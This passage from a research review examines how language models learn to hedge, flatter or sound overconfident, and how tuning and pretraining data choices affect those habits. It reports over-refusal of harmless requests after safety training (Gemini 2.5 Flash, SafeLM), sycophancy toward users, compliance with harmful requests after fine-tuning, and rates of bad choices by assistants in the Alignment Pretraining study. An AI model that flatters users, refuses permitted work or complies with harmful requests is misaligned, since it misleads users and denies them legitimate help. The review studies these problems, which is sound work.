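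Annotators can't place hedges correctly, since they don't know what the model knows. Earlier work addressed this by checking the model's answers. In their work on "linguistic calibration", Mielke and colleagues (2022) trained a separate classifier to predict whether a chatbot's answer was right, and used the prediction to control how confident the reply sounded. *R-Tuning* (2023) compared a model's answers with the correct ones, then added "I am sure" to the training examples the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" to the rest.

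In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema and colleagues (2025) trained models to hedge without needing to know the correct answers. In their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, they sample several of the model's answers to each question and measure how well they agree. They then add a matching hedge, such as "possibly", to the answers and fine-tune the model on them. They report that the model's wording reflected the variation in its answers much more faithfully after tuning, and that its accuracy on questions hardly changed.

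A model that gives the same wrong answer every time would still learn to state it without hedging. Reward training makes this more likely because it can concentrate probability on one answer until repeated samples all agree. Developers could try measuring agreement among samples from the base model instead, since its probabilities are usually better calibrated. *R-Tuning* avoids this problem by checking the model's answers against correct ones, but its two labels, "sure" and "unsure", can't express degrees of doubt.

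### Side effects

A model could score perfectly on several of the sycophancy tests by ignoring users altogether. In Irpan and colleagues' training prompts, the answer the user preferred was always wrong, and so was the suggested answer in the test, so a model that learned to avoid whatever the user suggested would score very well. Training the model on its own earlier responses limits this a little, since some of those responses contain the same mistake as the user. Mytsyk and colleagues count any change of answer as sycophancy, so their score can't be used to distinguish a stubborn model from an honest one either, though a model that always gave the same answer could be detected from its accuracy.

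In real conversations, what the user believes is often good evidence. Suppose a model gives "yes" a 70% probability, and a user who has the document in front of her says the answer is "no". If users in her position are right 90% of the time, the probability of "yes" should fall to

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9} \approx 21\%$$

A model trained to treat opinions as irrelevant would stay with "yes" and usually be wrong. Wei's invented users were sometimes right, but what they said about themselves had no connection to whether they were right, so the data couldn't teach a model when to give weight to a user's opinion. A fairer test would include both valid and mistaken corrections and measure how often the model accepts each.

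Irpan and colleagues found a related side effect when they used consistency training against jailbreaks, which are dangerous requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Flash became much better at refusing jailbreaks, but the share of harmless requests in a similar style that it answered fell from 98% to 73%. They had left out the usual training examples of answering such harmless requests, and including them might have prevented some of the loss.

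Coldness is harder to assess because none of the sycophancy experiments by Wei, Irpan or Mytsyk and their colleagues measured tone. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to be warm can make it more sycophantic, but this doesn't show that training against sycophancy makes a model cold. One could test this by showing the same weak essay to a model before and after the training, and asking readers to rate the kindness of its comments separately from their accuracy.

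## Filtering and rewriting pretraining text

The most direct test of inheritance is to pretrain two models on different text and then fine-tune them in the same way. Several groups have run such experiments, but none appears to have filtered or rewritten pretraining text specifically for overconfidence, hedging or flattery. Yang and colleagues recommend that efforts to reduce sycophancy start with the choice of pretraining data, but they only measured existing models. The computing time required is probably part of the reason for this gap. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, needed about 20,000 hours on H100 chips for each model they pretrained, and those models had only 6.9 billion parameters.

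### A corpus with doubt written into it

*It's All Training* (2026) is the closest experiment on how a corpus expresses doubt. It introduces SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens written by language models, mostly from Wikipedia articles. The models trained on SYNTH get no fine-tuning or preference training afterwards, so anything they learn about expressing doubt comes from this corpus.

In SYNTH, 20% of the questions written from the articles call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. Without them, every question in the corpus would have a confident answer and the model would learn to answer everything, much as a model might from a forum where people who don't know the answer stay silent. The reasoning before each answer also contains symbols that mark individual claims as certain or uncertain.

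To test the symbols, the researchers asked four models what they knew about subjects from the corpus. Another model split their answers into individual facts and checked them against Wikipedia. The table shows the share of facts the Wikipedia article supported, grouped by which symbols were more common in the reasoning.

| Parameters | Mostly "certain" | Mostly "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|
| 56 million | 17% | 17% |
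| 350 million | 35% | 25% |
| 600 million | 44% | 40% |
| 13 billion (1 billion active at a time) | 50% | 41% |

In the three larger models, the symbols predicted accuracy only weakly. These models also stated 15–20% fewer facts when they were mostly uncertain. Even the smallest model stated slightly fewer, although its symbols didn't predict accuracy.

The largest SYNTH model declined to describe 67% of the subjects missing from the corpus and 20% of those in it. OLMoE, a model of similar active size trained on web text, declined only 7% of the missing subjects. But its training data probably covered many of them, and 81% of its checkable claims about them were correct, compared with 62% for the SYNTH model. OLMoE had less reason to decline, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better at admitting ignorance.

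SYNTH shows that pretraining can teach a model to mark doubt with some accuracy. It doesn't show which part of the training data was responsible, because there was no matching corpus without the hedged questions. A version without the reasoning scored 9.1 points lower on TruthfulQA, but it also lacked the symbols that mark uncertainty, so the drop can't be attributed to the symbols alone. The symbols appear in the reasoning and not in the answer, so a model could mark a claim as uncertain and still word it confidently.

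### What quality filters do to tone

Ordinary quality filters can accidentally change the tone of a corpus. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a common method in which developers train a simple classifier to tell reference text, such as Wikipedia and books, from raw web pages, and then keep the pages that most resemble the reference text. The classifier uses single words and, in some versions, pairs of words, so a hedge such as "I think" could count for or against a page.

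FineWeb-Edu is a widely used collection of web text filtered for educational value. To build it, *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) had Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, then used a classifier trained on those ratings to reduce 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. *IMU-1* (2026) used the same classifier to select web pages for training a small language model, keeping those that scored above 2.75 in the first stage of training and above 3.2 in the second.

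*SmolLM2* (2025) contrasts FineWeb-Edu's educational material with the more varied and conversational text in DCLM, the dataset from *DataComp-LM*, and mixes them at 60% FineWeb-Edu to 40% DCLM. The filters used to build the two datasets rank sites differently. When *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared them on a 2021 web crawl, only 368 sites appeared in both lists of the top 1,000.

A filter can change tone by changing the mix of genres or by choosing particular pages within a genre. *Organize the Web* (2025) measures these two effects separately, using benchmark scores. The researchers sorted pages by topic and format (such as tutorial or forum thread), copied the proportions that a filter produced, and picked pages at random within each group. The proportions alone gave 84% of the average gain from FineWeb-Edu's filter and 35% of the average gain from DCLM's.

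FineWeb-Edu's filter works largely by changing which genres a model is trained on. People hedge and praise at different rates in different genres, so the filter must change the corpus's tone to some degree, but the direction is hard to guess. Lessons tend to state settled facts plainly, so a larger share of them could make a model sound more certain. Having fewer forum threads would remove many polite uses of "I think", but also many angry arguments.

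No one appears to have counted epistemic markers before and after a quality filter is applied. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (2012) reports hand-labelled collections in which roughly 23% of sentences from Wikipedia and 17% of those from biology articles expressed uncertainty. A quality filter might keep both kinds of text. Two filters that both favour "good" text could still move the rate in opposite directions. To measure a filter's effect, one could count markers in the pages it keeps and rejects, first overall and then within each genre.

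Filters can have the opposite of their expected effect. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering for quality made a model worse at recognizing toxic text but more likely to write it. In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues examined the kind of quality filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3 and found that its scores didn't correspond to factual accuracy. It also gave higher scores to school newspapers from wealthier areas. Such a filter could select for educated, confident prose whether or not the confidence was justified.

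### Labelling text and rewriting it

Developers can also keep all the text and label it. Korbak and colleagues (2023) scored pretraining text with a stand-in for human preferences and trained the model on the text together with a label for good or bad. Users can then ask for good text by starting the prompt with the good label. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report in *Safety Pretraining* that, in models with around 100 million parameters, this method produced less toxic text than fine-tuning.

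When pretraining text is labeled, the label is part of the context, so next-token loss is lowest when the model matches how often a habit appears under each label. Suppose 30 of 100 comments on amateur stories are flattering. A classifier correctly flags 24 of them and mistakenly flags 7 of the 70 honest comments. Of the 69 unflagged comments, 6 are flattering, so a model asked for the unflagged kind should flatter about 9% of the time instead of 30%. Deleting the flagged comments would give the same 9%, but the model would have seen few examples of the flattery it was supposed to avoid.

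Maini and colleagues went further and rewrote text. They scored web pages for harmfulness and pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on several data mixtures. All the models then received safety training, followed by ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to undo safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests obeyed |
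|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with examples of refusing | 25.1% |
| The same, with lessons on why the content is harmful | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made things worse. Maini and colleagues say this happened because the model had never seen harmful text and so hadn't learned how to respond to it. In their last step, which was close to Korbak's, they scattered a warning marker through the harmful text. When the finished model wrote, the software dropped the continuations most likely to lead to the marker. Compliance fell to about 8%, compared with about 30% when they added the marker only during fine-tuning.

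None of these tests measured tone, but the rewriting must have changed it. Rewriting a corpus to remove one habit could easily add another. The instructions required disclaimers before sensitive ideas and required every sentence to be safe when read on its own. In one example, a bare catalogue entry for a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent gently explains it to a child ("Oh, sweetie"). The rewritten corpus has more than 100 billion tokens, so a model trained on it is exposed to a great deal of cautious and reassuring prose.

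Rewriting can also change how certain a claim sounds. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) measures whether a sentence becomes more or less certain when a model rewrites it. The experiments use sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports, where dropping a "may" matters. Applying the same measure to a sample of rewritten pretraining text would show whether the rewriting made the corpus sound more or less certain.

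The finished model was too cautious, but pretraining may not be the cause. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found that the assistant version of SafeLM, the model from Maini and colleagues' *Safety Pretraining*, refused 33.2% of harmless requests. When they gave SafeLM's base model their own fine-tuning instead, the rate fell to 17.3%, close to the rate for their own models, so most of the excess depended on the fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues had found no increase in refusals on a different set of harmless requests.

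### Text about AI systems

A model could also inherit flattery and hedging from human descriptions of AI assistants, even when the descriptions themselves are blunt. Since the release of ChatGPT, people have complained a lot about chatbots that flatter and hedge. A base model trained on these complaints might predict flattery when a prompt introduces an AI assistant.

Tice and colleagues tested this idea for dangerous behaviour. They pretrained four models on the same web text, but removed most of the text about AI for one and added invented documents about AI systems behaving badly or well for two. The invented documents made up about 1% of the training text. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions. They had written documents for the scenarios in the first column of figures but not for those in the second.

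| Text about AI | Bad choices, scenarios with documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text, and the difference persisted after later training. After identical SFT and DPO, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unchanged model.

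This is good evidence that changing pretraining text can change how an assistant behaves, which is the hardest premise of the inheritance argument to test. It is only indirect evidence about tone, because the scores combine scenarios about sycophancy with scenarios about many other topics. Choosing the honest action from a list is also different from writing an honest comment on a bad poem. Each model came from a single training run, but chance is unlikely to explain an effect as large as that of the good examples.

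Minder and colleagues added the desired behaviour to a 500-billion-token corpus by inserting short comments into about 10% of its documents. In each comment, an assistant reflected on the document in the first person and cited articles from a written set of values. After the same fine-tuning, models trained on the comments throughout pretraining made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, but models trained on them only at the end did not. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, got most of the benefit from documents added near the end of pretraining, perhaps because many of their test scenarios matched the documents.

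Minder and colleagues come close to showing that a model can inherit a habit of wording. They removed from the fine-tuning data every example that cited a particular article. The model that had read the comments in pretraining still cited that article, on average, 21% as often as it did after the full fine-tuning, while an ordinary model never cited it. A phrase that occurs only in pretraining can therefore reappear in an assistant's replies. But the fine-tuning still taught the model to cite other articles, so it had learned the general habit at both stages. The main tests of values don't measure hedging, because the researchers compared the probabilities of fixed options. They used fixed options partly because models this small often hedged or refused when they wrote freely.

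### Reasons to keep biased text

Hedges often mark claims that are less likely to be true. Suppose a corpus contains 60 plain claims, of which 57 (95%) are true, and 40 hedged claims, of which 24 (60%) are true. If a developer deletes the hedges to make the text more decisive, all 100 claims become plain and only 81% of them are true. Deleting the hedged claims themselves would keep the plain ones reliable, but the model would have no examples of how to write about unsettled questions, which users will also ask about.

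A model also has to recognize flattery to avoid it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) found a direction for sycophancy very early in pretraining, and later training can only suppress such a direction if the model has one. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* supports this argument with its finding that filtering out toxic text made models less likely to write it but also worse at identifying it.

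Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, explain why some bad text might make a habit easier to correct. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They measure the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} \lvert v_i \cdot v_j \rvert$$

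where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are directions of length 1. Suppose the directions for flattery and deserved encouragement overlap by 0.8. Subtracting one unit of flattery from the model's activations then also removes 0.8 units of encouragement, and the model turns cold. With an overlap of 0.2, it would lose only 0.2 units. In a toy model, a rare concept became less entangled as Li and colleagues added more examples of it.

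They then pretrained OLMo-1B on clean web text with increasing amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the total. The base models wrote more toxic text as the share rose, but they also got better at detecting it. When the researchers steered the models away from toxicity by adjusting their activations, those trained on some 4chan text became less toxic than the one trained on none, though too much 4chan text reversed the benefit.

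The case for keeping flattery is weaker than the case for keeping toxic text. Li and colleagues tested only toxicity, in small models, and their clean corpus contained very little of it. Flattery is common in ordinary writing, so a model would probably see plenty even after a strict filter. Keeping bad text also helps only if the model is corrected later, since the extra toxic text made uncorrected models worse. Removal sometimes helps, as it did when Tice and colleagues filtered text about AI. However, they also found that, after SFT and DPO, the model trained on added examples of bad behaviour chose badly less often than the model trained on unchanged data. This fits the idea that later training can more easily correct what a model already represents clearly.

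### When the text comes from other models

Language models wrote the SYNTH corpus, Maini's rewritten pages, Tice's invented documents and Minder's inserted comments. Even if one of these had changed a model's tone, it would have shown that models copy other models rather than human writers. Ordinary web text now has the same problem because models wrote some of it.

The 22.5% that Liang and colleagues estimated for computer-science abstracts covers only one genre and is two years old. A figure for the whole web still wouldn't give the share in a training corpus, because filters change it. If models wrote a share $s$ of the pages, and a filter keeps a fraction $k_m$ of their pages and $k_h$ of people's, the share afterwards is

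$$\frac{s\,k_m}{s\,k_m + (1-s)\,k_h}$$

Suppose models wrote 20% of new pages and a filter keeps 8% of the human-written ones. If it keeps 30% of the model-written pages, they will make up 48% of the filtered pages. If it keeps only 3% of them, because most are spam, they will make up 9%.

Quality filters may favour text written by models. SYNTH, a corpus written entirely by models, scored higher for educational value than the web collections when its developers had an automated judge rate several corpora. The classifier used to filter FineWeb-Edu also learned from a language model's ratings. Some developers add model-written text on purpose, and IMU-1's developers included a collection of synthetic textbooks.

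Pretraining data for recent base models can include text written by earlier models, which makes it hard to say what counts as "human text". If a new base model validates users more often than people do, it may have learned this from assistant conversations posted online. Counting hedges in its corpus wouldn't give a human baseline either, because the count would include hedges that models wrote and miss those that models removed from people's writing, as may already have happened in scientific abstracts. One could pretrain one model on pages from before late 2022 and another on later pages, matched by topic and format. If only the second model flattered more than people do, the likeliest source would be text from assistants, though people's own writing may also have changed.
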